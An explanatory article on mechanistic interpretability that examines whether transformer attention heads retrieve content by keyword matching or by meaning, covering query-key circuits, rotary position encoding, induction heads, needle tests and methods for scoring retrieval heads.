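# Testing whether transformer attention heads retrieve content by keyword matching

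## How an attention head selects and passes on information

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Nearly every such model is a transformer, the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced for machine translation. Its attention heads carry information from one token to another. At each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, combines their information in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the model's running state. Models have many heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) compared four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which have either 784 or 1,024 heads each.

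Researchers describe all this in the language of search. Heads have queries, keys and values, and some are called retrieval heads. This language suggests a simple account in which a head picks an earlier token because the same word appears at the current position, as in a keyword search. Dinh, Ding and colleagues defend a version of this account in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026). Their keywords-as-cues hypothesis holds that salient words are the cues that start retrieval. On the rival account, a head selects by related meaning, so "physician" in a question can pick out "doctor" in the text. Telling the two accounts apart takes some care because a head compares vectors, and by the middle of a model those vectors are only loosely tied to the words at their positions.

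### One lookup in numbers

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each token position then has its own running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its results back, so whatever one layer writes stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. A layer consists of attention heads working in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network (or MLP) that processes each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next.

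A head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, which gives it three vectors at every position. The query is the vector on the looking side of the comparison, the key is what a position offers for matching, and the value is what the head passes on if it reads that position. With the vectors for all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

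softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key, 128 in all four of Bayram's models.

In this example, d = 4, so √d = 2, and the text has three tokens. The head is computing its output for the third token, whose query is (1, 2, 0, 1). Each value has only two numbers, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Position | Key | Query · key | Score | e^score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
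| 1 | (2, 2, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (0, 10) |
| 3 | (1, −1, 2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (5, 5) |

The dot product of the query with the first key is 1×2 + 2×2 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 6, and dividing by √d gives a score of 3. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, here 23.80. The head's mixture is 0.844 × (10, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 10) + 0.042 × (5, 5), or about (8.65, 1.35), most of which comes from position 1.

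The exponential widens the gap between the positions. Position 1's dot product is three times position 2's, but its weight is more than seven times as large. Without the division by √d, position 1 would get 98% of the weight. *Attention Is All You Need* includes the division because dot products tend to grow with the number of dimensions in the vectors, and very large ones push softmax into a region where training gets almost no signal.

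Position 3 has a score of zero and still receives 4% of the weight. A position gets a weight of exactly zero only if its score is minus infinity, which is how transformers keep a token from reading the tokens after it. Because the weights must sum to one, a head with nothing to fetch still has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first token, so a large weight alone is poor evidence that anything matched. A position that receives weight this way is usually called an attention sink, after *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, a 2023 paper by Xiao and colleagues that *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) cites. Elhage and colleagues point out that the value vector at such a position tends to be small, so a head can give it a large weight and pass on very little. They therefore scale each weight by the length of the value vector before they interpret a head's pattern.

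### Where a head reads and what it writes

Before the mixture enters the residual stream, the head multiplies it by a fourth matrix, W_O. Writing x_i for the residual stream at the current position and x_j for an earlier one, Elhage and colleagues regroup the four matrices into two pairs. Leaving out the scaling, the score is

x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

and what the head writes, if it gives position j its full weight, is

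(W_O W_V) x_j.

The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes. Within a single head, the two circuits are independent. Values don't affect the attention weights, and queries and keys affect the output only through those weights.

In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, this separation produces a characteristic mistake. Suppose one head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's output doesn't depend on which preposition is attending to "keep", so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

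The separation between where a head attends and what it writes matters equally when identifying retrieval heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with a question whose answer is a character named Yuki and a text in which the relevant phrase is "Eiffel Tower". One head gives the phrase an attention weight of 0.30 but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki". Another gives it a weight of 0.08 and contributes 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". Ranking the two by attention would favor the first, even though the second contributes to the answer.

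The keyword-matching claim concerns only the QK circuit. A head can select words by meaning and copy them verbatim, or select by an exact word and write something else, so evidence of copying doesn't show how the head selects. Grouped-query attention, used in many recent models, also complicates testing because several heads share one set of keys and values, so an intervention on a key affects all of them.

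### What a key holds after the first layer

In the first layer, a head computes its keys from token embeddings, so it makes sense to speak of "the key of the word Oslo". From the second layer on, the input to W_K is a residual stream to which earlier heads have added information from other positions. The key at "Oslo" may then reflect the word before it, the sentence around it, or something an MLP has computed from both.

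A model sometimes has to gather context just to put a word together. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a tokenizer has a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front but splits the name into "R" and "alph" without one. A test for identical tokens would miss the match between the two forms. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that attend to the last token of a multi-token word and copy the whole word, so a position can represent more than its own token.

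Context also enters keys because some lookups cannot work without it. Suppose a text contains "Anna chose Oslo" and "Ben chose Rome", and later "Anna chose". The word before each city is the same, so the key at "Oslo" has to carry information about Anna from two tokens back. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, tested this type of lookup in a small model in which they controlled how far back the key-building layer could reach. When the name was out of reach, swapping the two names changed the correct answer but left every key unchanged, so the model could not tell the records apart. When the name was within reach, cutting the connection that brought it in caused the same failure, which was repaired by restoring the original keys but not by restoring the original values.

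### Position inside the score

The formula above has no term for word order. Apart from the block on later tokens, shuffling the keys and values together would leave the result unchanged. Most open models supply the missing information with rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point through an angle proportional to its position in the text. A query at position m and a key at position n turn by different amounts, but their dot product depends only on the difference:

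(R_m q)ᵀ (R_n k) = qᵀ R_(n−m) k

where R_m is the rotation for position m. The values stay unrotated, so the encoding acts on the QK circuit and leaves the OV circuit alone.

If the query and the key are both (1, 0) in a pair that turns by one radian per token, their dot product is the cosine of the distance between them, which is −0.99 at three tokens and 0.96 at six. Identical content in this pair can therefore score as a near-perfect mismatch or a near-perfect match, depending on the distance. Other pairs turn far more slowly, because in the original recipe the i-th pair turns by 10000^(−2(i−1)/d) radians per token. For d = 128, the slowest pair needs about 54,000 tokens for a full circle and barely changes over a page of text. Su and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the score that tends to fall as the distance grows.

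Over long distances, matching seems to depend mostly on the slow pairs. Bayram set the 32 slowest of the 128 dimensions to zero in heads that fetch a passphrase from a long text, and the share of correct answers dropped from 1.00 to 0.18. Zeroing 32 randomly chosen dimensions left it at 0.98. With rotary encoding, the same query gives the same word different scores at different distances, so an experiment that changes a word and also shifts its position mixes the effects of both changes.

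### An induction head at work

Induction heads perform the best-understood lookup in a transformer. If a prompt contains "Anna Oslo" and later "Anna" again, a model with induction heads will tend to continue with "Oslo". Cheng and colleagues break the process into carrying, matching and copying.

A head in an earlier layer attends to the token immediately before the current one. At "Oslo", it attends to "Anna" and adds information about "Anna" to the residual stream at that position. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key at "Oslo" from that stream, and its key matrix extracts the information about the preceding token. When the model reaches the second "Anna", the head's query represents "Anna" as the current token. The query matches the key at "Oslo", so the attention score is high and the head attends there. The OV circuit then copies the attended token, "Oslo", by raising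 its logit.

The head selected "Oslo" because its key and the query both represent the same word, which makes this a very clear case of keyword matching. Comparing only the word at the reading end ("Anna") with the word at the other end ("Oslo") would wrongly suggest that no keyword was involved, because the matched word is different from the word at the selected position.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens followed by a repeat of the same sequence. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. This is a strict test because the model can't use regularities learned in training to predict how a random sequence continues.

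There is also causal evidence for the role of the key. Cheng and colleagues overwrote the information carried at the source position with information from a different prompt, then restored only the original key inside the attention layer. In the released model Qwen3.5-4B, overwriting reduced the right answer's lead over a wrong one by 1.44 logits, and restoring the key alone recovered 1.42. Restoring the value or the query recovered much less. Most of the models in these experiments are hybrids that combine attention with recurrent or sliding-window layers, so applying the numbers to ordinary transformers requires some caution.

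An induction head is not necessarily a keyword matcher. Olsson and colleagues suggested that in large models, similar circuits complete patterns from tokens that are alike but not identical. Cheng and colleagues took a small model with a literal induction circuit, froze everything except the embeddings of the cue words, and trained those embeddings so that a word would retrieve the label beside another word of the same category. For example, "pleasant" would retrieve the label beside "wonderful". Accuracy rose from 36% to 100%. The same attention weights can therefore match by word or by category, depending on the vectors they receive.

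### Fetching from the prompt and recalling from the weights

"Retrieval" also commonly refers to producing a fact stored in a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. For example, a model can complete "The capital of Norway is" with "Oslo" even though "Oslo" appears nowhere in the prompt. Attention can draw only on the prompt and the text generated so far, because keys and values exist only for those positions.

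The confusion is understandable because attention heads also take part in recall, bringing "capital" and "Norway" together at the position where the answer is due. The terms overlap too. Dinh and colleagues cite 2021 work by Geva and colleagues that describes feed-forward layers as key-value memories, with keys that respond to patterns in the text. Those keys are fixed weights, whereas an attention head computes new keys for every prompt.

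Gema and colleagues disabled 50 heads in the model Qwen3-8B that they had identified as writing answers drawn from the prompt. On questions about a long text, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to zero, but the model did as well as before on simple sums and on questions such as which country Paris belongs to.

Dinh and colleagues test their hypothesis on memorised books. They give a model 512 tokens from a book in Project Gutenberg and keep the passages whose next 40 tokens it reproduces word for word. Those 40 tokens are not in the prompt, though some of the names in them may be, so the continuation must come largely from the model's weights. If disabling certain words spoils the continuation, those words served as cues for recall. This test does not show whether heads use the same cues to retrieve content from a prompt.

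### Swaps, ablations and needle tests

A swap replaces some of a model's internal vectors on one prompt with those from another. The general technique is called activation patching. Suppose one prompt pairs Anna with Oslo and Ben with Rome, a second pairs them the other way round, and both end in "Anna". Running the first prompt with the induction head's keys from the second should change the answer from "Oslo" to "Rome", because the key that carries "Anna" is now at "Rome". Cheng and colleagues' restoration is also a swap, from an intact run into a damaged one.

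An ablation disables a component to see what fails. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, which can put later layers in states that did not occur in training. Gema and colleagues instead replace a head's query with its average over a sample of prompts, so the head keeps working but no longer responds to the current text. An ablation also needs a comparison. For example, Bayram found that masking 87 retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads had no effect.

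That experiment used a needle test, which hides one relevant statement (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks about it. Bayram's haystack comes from old books. The needle is "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random characters, and the question is "What is the secret passphrase?" Because the characters are random, the model can't recall them from training. But the question and needle share the words "secret passphrase", so a keyword search would find the needle. A model that passes could therefore be matching words, meanings or both.

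*NoLiMa* (2025), a benchmark named for "no literal matching", removes that shortcut by minimizing the word overlap between question and needle. In one example, the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The only word they share is "to". To answer, the model must recall from its weights that the opera house is in Dresden and retrieve Yuki's name from the prompt, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at either step. A right answer is also ambiguous, because earlier layers may already have written something like "Dresden" into the residual stream at the opera house's position. A later head could then match the question's "Dresden" to that representation, even though the word isn't in the needle.

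## Turning the keyword idea into predictions that can fail

The keyword account of attention grew out of experiments on human memory, in which an exact copy of a word was sometimes a poor cue for recalling it. In the 1960s, psychologists disagreed about what makes one word a good cue for another. Some thought "meat" helps a person recall "steak" because the two words are generally associated. Endel Tulving held that a cue works only if the person stored its relation to the word along with the word itself.

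Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, tested these views against each other. In their second experiment, people studied lists of 24 words, each next to a weakly related word, such as "knife" next to "STEAK". They recalled about 18 words when tested with the same weak cues, but about 5.5 when tested with strong associates such as "meat", which was no better than with no cues. Strong associates did help people who had studied the words alone. Thomson (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that he had begun the research partly as an attack on Tulving and had ended up supporting him.

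Tulving and Thomson's encoding specificity principle, set out in 1973, is that "what is stored determines what retrieval cues are effective". Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, describe the experiment behind it. People studied pairs such as "whisky–WATER", later wrote down the words that "lake" brought to mind, and then circled any they had studied. They recognised only 24% of the studied words they had written down, but recalled 63% of the studied words when they saw "whisky" again. The usual explanation is that they had stored water as a drink, while "lake" brought to mind water as a place to swim. Hannon and Craik's own first experiment supported this only in part. Recognition reached 46% and 53% when both contexts related to the word in the same way, but one of the two mismatched conditions also reached 46%.

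The effect doesn't require a study phase. In *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, Muter (1978) asked people to pick out famous surnames from a list and then to supply the same surnames from a first name and a short description. They had failed to recognise 53% of the names they later recalled. Muter favoured the explanation that a word has several entries in memory, one for each shade of meaning, and that a test can lead people to the wrong entry. A transformer also gives the same word different vectors in different contexts, so a repeated word need not produce a good match there either.

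These results are not clear evidence against keyword matching, because the cue that worked, "whisky", was an exact repeat of a word from the study list. Testing "bourbon" instead would have shown whether the wording mattered or only the meaning.

The principle is also hard to refute. In Thomson and Tulving's first experiment, people who had studied words with weak cues still recalled somewhat more when given strong associates (13.9 words) than when given no cues (10.7), which a strict version of the principle rules out. Thomson and Tulving suggested that some participants had ignored the weak cues, and designed the second experiment to make people use them. That was reasonable, but a researcher who can always revise the guess about what people stored can explain almost any result. With a transformer, researchers can state in advance what the keys should hold, then inspect the keys to check.

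### From human memory to queries and keys

Van Dyke and Lewis (2003), in *Distinguishing effects of structure and decay on attachment and repair*, applied the idea of retrieval cues to reading. In this theory, readers find a verb's subject by comparing the verb's requirements with all the candidates at once, instead of searching back through the sentence. One example begins "The secretary forgot the student who knew the exam was important" and ends "was standing in the hallway". The last verb needs a singular noun that serves as a subject. "Student" fits, but so does "exam", which makes the right noun harder to retrieve. Van Dyke and Lewis counted nine overlapping features in the words between "student" and the last verb, compared with six in a version where the student "was waiting for the exam". The cues are grammatical features, so readers can retrieve "student" even though it has no word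 in common with the verb.

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, describe a broad family of memory systems in which keys serve as addresses and values hold content. Transformer attention is one member. It measures similarity with a scaled dot product and uses softmax to widen the gap between close matches. They compare keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find a subject but contains none of the book's discussion of it. Keys can come from a learned mapping, as in a transformer, but they can also be random, or drift slowly so that items stored close together in time have similar addresses. In a small simulation, Gershman and colleagues trained two-dimensional keys and values to return one of two classes. The keys, which did not have to resemble words, moved into opposite quadrants for the two classes, where a dot product separates them well, and the values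 came to represent the content to be returned.

In January 2026, Dinh and colleagues combined this work into two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 is that queries encode retrieval cues, keys index the candidate memories by those cues, and values store the content. Hypothesis 2, the keywords-as-cues hypothesis, is that the cues are "salient lexical tokens" tied to the relevant memory. Hypothesis 2 goes well beyond the psychology, because encoding specificity allows any cue that a person stored with the item, and the cues in Van Dyke and Lewis's theory aren't words.

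Dinh and colleagues also point to 2023 work by Eldan and Russinovich, who replaced a topic's keywords with generic placeholders to make a model forget the topic. The model became much worse at recalling facts about it. But this method retrains the model, so it may damage the memory itself and not just the cue for it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The two hypotheses invite three different claims, and evidence for one can easily pass for evidence for another.

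The *roles claim* is Hypothesis 1. Much of it follows from the attention formula, but its predictions about behaviour can fail. If an experimenter disrupts the matching but leaves the values intact, the model should fail to find the answer. If the experimenter supplies another prompt's values, the model should produce that prompt's answer. Dinh and colleagues' swaps came out broadly this way.

The *matching claim* is that a head selects a position because the query and the key represent the same word. A keyword search inside a head would work this way, though Dinh and colleagues don't state the claim for individual heads.

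The *necessity claim* is that recall fails without certain salient words. Dinh and colleagues tested it by disabling either keywords or randomly chosen words, and in most of their models disabling keywords had a larger effect. The claim can fail only if researchers list the keywords before the test. Otherwise they can call any word a keyword once they see that disabling it does damage.

A simple head shows how the roles claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a prompt lists "violin", "hammer" and "apple" and then asks for the fruit. The head's keys have four dimensions, three of which stand for instruments, tools and fruit. The key at "apple" is (0, 0, 2, 0), and the other two words each have a 2 in their own dimension. The query is (0, 0, 4, 0). "Apple" gets a dot product of 8 and, after scaling, a score of 4. The other two words score 0, so "apple" takes 96% of the weight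 among the three words. The query acted as a cue, the key as an index and the value as content. But the head matched a category, and "something edible that grows on trees" could produce the same query without the word "fruit".

Either the matching claim or the necessity claim can also be true without the other. A head may match exact words while another head finds the same passage by meaning, so disabling the words changes nothing. Or a word may be necessary because the answer contains it. If no head can read "Alice" in the prompt, the model may fail to write "Alice" in the continuation, whether or not "Alice" served as a cue for anything else.

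### What "early" means in each test

Dinh and colleagues place keywords in the "initial stage of retrieval", the matching that comes before the model has the content. "Initial" here refers to the order of steps in retrieval, not to early layers or the first tokens of the prompt. In an induction head, for example, the match is the first step in fetching the answer, but it cannot happen in the first layer, and the matched word can be anywhere earlier in the prompt.

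Swapping keys while leaving values unchanged tests the matching step. Disabling the keys of keywords also tests it, at least as Dinh and colleagues did it for most of their models, because they picked heads whose keys responded strongly to keywords rather than picking by depth. Neither result shows that keywords matter most in early layers. Testing that would require repeating the intervention one layer at a time. Testing claims about the first tokens of a prompt requires moving the keyword without changing its wording. The very first position is a poor choice because it often serves as an attention sink.

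Rewording a prompt also tests the matching step, but only if the experimenter measures attention. If the experimenter records only the answer, a change in that answer could come from any layer and from either recall or retrieval.

### The best case for the other accounts

Meaning matching is useful to a language model because the same question can appear in many wordings. It may also arise without special machinery, because words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. A head that responds to "physician" will therefore respond somewhat to "doctor" unless it has been trained to distinguish them. Cheng and colleagues retrained embeddings so that a literal induction circuit could retrieve by category, which shows that the attention weights don't prevent meaning matching. But the memory experiments limit this account. "Meat" was a strong associate of "steak" and still failed as a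 cue when people had studied "steak" beside "knife". Retrieval may depend on a word's meaning in its context, which a transformer's keys can carry from the second layer on.

A head can use position or order alone to choose where to attend. For example, some heads always read the previous token, and induction heads depend on a head of this kind. Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Linking In-Context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* that induction heads resemble the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, a theory of how people recall lists. In that theory, remembering an item brings back the context in which it occurred, and the context then cues items from nearby in the list, especially those that came next. Heads of this type often appeared in the intermediate and late layers, and ablating them suggested that they help models learn from their prompts. Order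 may therefore explain where a head attends after a match, but not the match itself, which in an induction head depends on a repeated token.

The account based on neighbouring tokens has the strongest structural argument. Suppose the text contains "physician Oslo" and later "physician" again. Because a position in a transformer cannot read later positions, the vector at the first "physician" cannot contain "Oslo". A head that attends to that word finds the right record but not the answer. To return "Oslo", a head has to attend to the position of "Oslo" or a later one, as an induction head does. The "whisky–WATER" experiment has the same structure, since the useful cue was the neighbour of the word that people had to recall. In its literal form, this account is still keyword matching and differs from a plain keyword search only in where the head attends.

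### Predictions for one small prompt

The accounts make different predictions about where one head attends from the last word of the prompt "physician Oslo lawyer Rome physician", assuming each word is a single token. The synonym and the translation replace only the first "physician", while the nonsense string replaces both. The table has two rows for "moved" because it can mean either reversing the order of the two records or putting a word between the first "physician" and "Oslo".

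A synonym will rarely score exactly as high as the original word or as low as an unrelated one. One way to grade the result is to compare three scores at the same distance:

(synonym − unrelated) / (same word − unrelated)

A pure word matcher would come out near 0 and a pure meaning matcher near 1. If the scores are 5 for the same word, 4 for the synonym and 1 for an unrelated word, the result is 0.75, which is closer to meaning matching. The attention weights would look more like word matching, because softmax would give the same word 2.7 times the weight of the synonym if both were present. An experimenter should therefore choose the measure and the cut-off before running the test.

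The table takes "same word" to mean a word that is actually in the text. Otherwise, any response to a synonym could be explained by saying that an earlier layer had written "physician" into the key at "doctor", as in the opera house example, and the keyword matching claim could never fail. The nonsense string is a weaker test than it looks, because identical strings tend to produce similar vectors, and a head that normally matches meanings may respond to that similarity. The test is most informative for a head that responded to neither the synonym nor the translation.

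Repeating the keyword should split attention between the matches. If one match holds 90% of the attention weight and a second appears with the same score, each ends up with about 47%. Psychologists call a similar effect cue overload, in which a cue with too many associations becomes less effective (Wheeler and Gabbert, 2017, *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall*).

The table leaves out the last word's attention to itself. For the position account, it uses a head that always reads three tokens back.

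| Prompt | Same word | Related meaning | Position | Neighbouring token as address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: physician Oslo lawyer Rome physician | First "physician" | First "physician" | "Oslo" | "Oslo" |
| Synonym: doctor Oslo lawyer Rome physician | No match | "doctor" | "Oslo" | No match |
| Translated: médecin Oslo lawyer Rome physician | No match | "médecin", if the model represents both languages alike | "Oslo" | No match |
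| Nonsense in both places: blicket Oslo lawyer Rome blicket | First "blicket" | Weak match or none | "Oslo" | "Oslo" |
| Record moved: lawyer Rome physician Oslo physician | First "physician" | First "physician" | "Rome" | "Oslo" |
| Keyword moved away from answer: physician in Oslo lawyer Rome physician | First "physician" | First "physician" | "Oslo" | "in" |
| Repeated: physician Oslo lawyer Rome physician Paris physician | Split between the two earlier "physician" tokens | Split between the two earlier "physician" tokens | "Rome" | Split between "Oslo" and "Paris" |

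## Choosing which heads to test

The table above gives predictions for where one head will attend, but a model such as Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Researchers usually score all of them on some task and test only the few that score highest. This selection can determine the result. If the relevant passage repeats words from the question, heads that match words will score well, and later tests will show that "retrieval heads" match words. For most of their models, Dinh and colleagues picked heads whose keys responded strongly to keywords, so their results can show that such heads exist and matter, but not that heads usually work this way.

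### Heads that copy

Retrieval heads got their name from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They used needle tests in which the model has to repeat the needle. A head earns credit for a token if, while the model is generating that token, the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token in the needle. The score of head h is

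retrieval score = |g_h| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set that the head copied. Wu and colleagues averaged this over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1.

According to the paper, under 5% of heads passed, though the share ranged from about 3% to 6% across models, and between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero. Retrieval depended heavily on the few that passed. In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long texts, masking the top 20 heads reduced needle accuracy to 63.6%, while masking 20 random heads left it at 94.7%. Masking more than 50 of the top heads brought it below 50%. In a Mistral model, masking retrieval heads also hurt answers to questions about recent news articles, but it made little difference when the model answered directly from stored knowledge.

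These results establish that the heads help the model repeat text from the prompt, but not how the heads find that text. The score compares the token a head attends to with the token the model generates, whereas keyword matching is a relation between the query and the key. An induction head can score well without using the question. Suppose the needle has ten tokens and the model has just generated the first. The induction head attends to the token after it in the needle, which the model generates next. If this repeats for the remaining tokens, the head can get a score of 0.9, for nine of the ten tokens, even though another head found the needle.

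The score also misses any head that reads one word and writes another. Wu and colleagues argue that retrieval heads do more than copy, and they give examples in which masking 100 of them ruins a paraphrase. In one, the model had to reword a sentence about an invented place, "Virelia's Crescent Lake". With the retrieval heads masked, it wrote about a cascade at "Vire's Crest" instead. A failure to copy names could explain the damage, because a good paraphrase has to keep the invented name, and the version written with 100 random heads masked kept it exactly.

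### Heads that attend to the evidence

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement to copy. Their rule, QRHead, measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to the passage that contains the evidence:

QRscore(h) = (1/|q|) Σ_i Σ_j A_h(i → j)

Here i runs over the tokens of the question q, j runs over the tokens of the evidence, and A_h(i → j) is the attention weight from i to j. The rule requires examples with the evidence marked, but not their answers. To choose one set of heads, Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions about long chat histories.

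The two rules pick quite different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 32 heads under each rule have only 8 in common, and the top 64 have 32 in common. Masking the top 32 QRHeads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though that test was used to select them.

Zhang and colleagues changed both the rule and the data, so they tested the two changes separately. They used the attention of 16 selected heads to rank documents in a collection of search tasks. On Llama, copying heads chosen on needle tests scored 43.4. Switching to QRscore on the same needle tests raised the score to 46.8, and switching to questions from real Google searches raised it to 47.5, so most of the gain came from the rule. Random variation in the examples explains little of the difference between rules. When Zhang and colleagues applied QRscore to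 three separate samples of 128 questions, any two of the top-64 lists shared at least 50 heads.

A high QRscore still doesn't mean that the head can tell the right passage from a wrong one. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore score a head by

exp(s⁺/t) / (exp(s⁺/t) + Σ exp(s⁻/t))

where s⁺ is the head's attention to the right document, each s⁻ is its attention to a wrong one, and t is a constant that sets how sharply the score separates them. Suppose head A gives 0.30 to the right document and 0.40 to a wrong one, while head B gives 0.10 and 0.01. QRscore prefers A. With t = 0.1, the contrastive score is 0.27 for A and 0.71 for B.

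The difference shows when the wrong documents look very similar to the right one. On a task that asks for duplicates of a question, the heads that QRscore chose in Qwen3-4B scored 61.0 at ranking documents, while all the model's heads together scored 71.3. Heads chosen by contrast scored 81.2. In Granite 3.2 8B, though, using all the heads worked best on this task.

Shared words are a more serious problem for testing the keyword account. If the question and the needle both contain "passphrase", a head that links the two occurrences gets a higher QRscore even if it never attends to the code that answers the question. Scoring only attention to the answer removes this effect but can still select heads that match words. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose heads by their attention from question to answer and found that these were token-matching heads.

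### Heads that write toward the answer

LOCOS, or Logit-Contribution Scoring, measures what a head writes. Gema and colleagues designed it for cases in which the answer can't be found by matching the question's words. For each position j in the text, it calculates

φ_j = a_j · u_yᵀ W_O v_j

Here a_j is the attention weight on position j, W_O v_j is the head's output if all its attention were on position j, and u_y is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of the correct token y. Multiplying by u_yᵀ projects the head's output onto u_y, so φ_j estimates how much the head raises the logit of y by attending to position j.

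A head could raise that logit wherever it reads, for example because the answer is a common name. LOCOS therefore subtracts the contribution from outside the needle, scaled to the needle's length. With n tokens in the needle and N in the text, the score at one step is

Σ_needle φ_j − n/(N − n) · Σ_elsewhere φ_j

Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens. Suppose the needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. An average stretch of 12 other tokens then contributes about 0.23, so the score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. The final score is the average over every step where the model generates a correct answer token, using only trials in which it answered well enough.

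Gema and colleagues tested the rule on NoLiMa, where the question and needle share almost no words. The table shows the effect of disabling 50 heads in Qwen3-8B. ROUGE-L measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and they computed it on 800 trials that they had not used to choose the heads.

| Rule for choosing the heads | Task for choosing them | ROUGE-L after disabling 50 |
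|---|---|---|
| None disabled | – | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | NoLiMa | 0.000 |
| Attention-only contrast | NoLiMa | 0.148 |
| Copying score | Needle test | 0.292 |
| Copying score | NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads never took the score below 0.358. The copying score does badly on NoLiMa because it detects almost nothing there. Its best head averages 0.97 on needle tests but 0.03 on NoLiMa. Copying is possible, since the answer "Yuki" appears in the needle, but according to Gema and colleagues, the heads' largest attention weight rarely falls on the word the model generates.

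The attention-only contrast is a control that still compares the needle with other positions but replaces φ_j with the attention weight a_j, which removes any information about what the head writes. On Qwen3-8B, this control accounts for more than half of the difference between LOCOS and the copying score on the same task, and measuring the output accounts for the rest. LOCOS also had a large advantage over the control on Qwen3-32B, where disabling 50 heads chosen by LOCOS left a score of 0.077, compared with 0.346 for heads chosen by the control. The two rules did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

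On Gemma-3-27B, the control did better: disabling 20 heads chosen by attention alone reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for 20 LOCOS heads. One possible reason is that LOCOS treats a head's output as if it went straight to the final logits, ignoring what later layers do to it. Gema and colleagues tried to correct for this with a tuned lens, a learned linear map for each layer that approximates the effect of later layers. The correction closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads but made the choice of the first few worse, so ignoring later layers doesn't explain the result.

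This shortcut also matters for the keyword question. A head in a middle layer might find the right passage and leave a signal that a later head uses to fetch the answer. LOCOS gives the middle-layer head a low score if its output doesn't point toward "Yuki". The heads that LOCOS does select may therefore be poor places to look for the original match. In Qwen3-8B, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads with shared keys all lie in layers 29 to 34 of 36. By that depth, earlier layers have had many chances to write "Dresden" into the position of the opera house.

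Disabling the same LOCOS heads also lowered scores on ordinary needle tests in five of the six models, although by less than on NoLiMa, so these heads are not purely "meaning heads" either. Their advantage over copying heads depends on the task. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, disabling 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08. In the two Gemma models and OLMo, however, disabling copying heads reduced accuracy on MuSiQue more than disabling LOCOS heads did. The comparison did not include QRHead.

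### The charge of circularity

LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the correct answer. Disabling them lowers that logit, which might be enough to worsen the score even if the heads don't retrieve anything.

Gema and colleagues answered this by disabling the lowest-ranked heads. They interpret a strongly negative score to mean that a head contributes a lot to the answer, but from outside the needle. If any large contribution were enough, disabling these heads should do as much damage as disabling the top ones. But ROUGE-L stayed close to its starting level, as it did when they disabled random heads.

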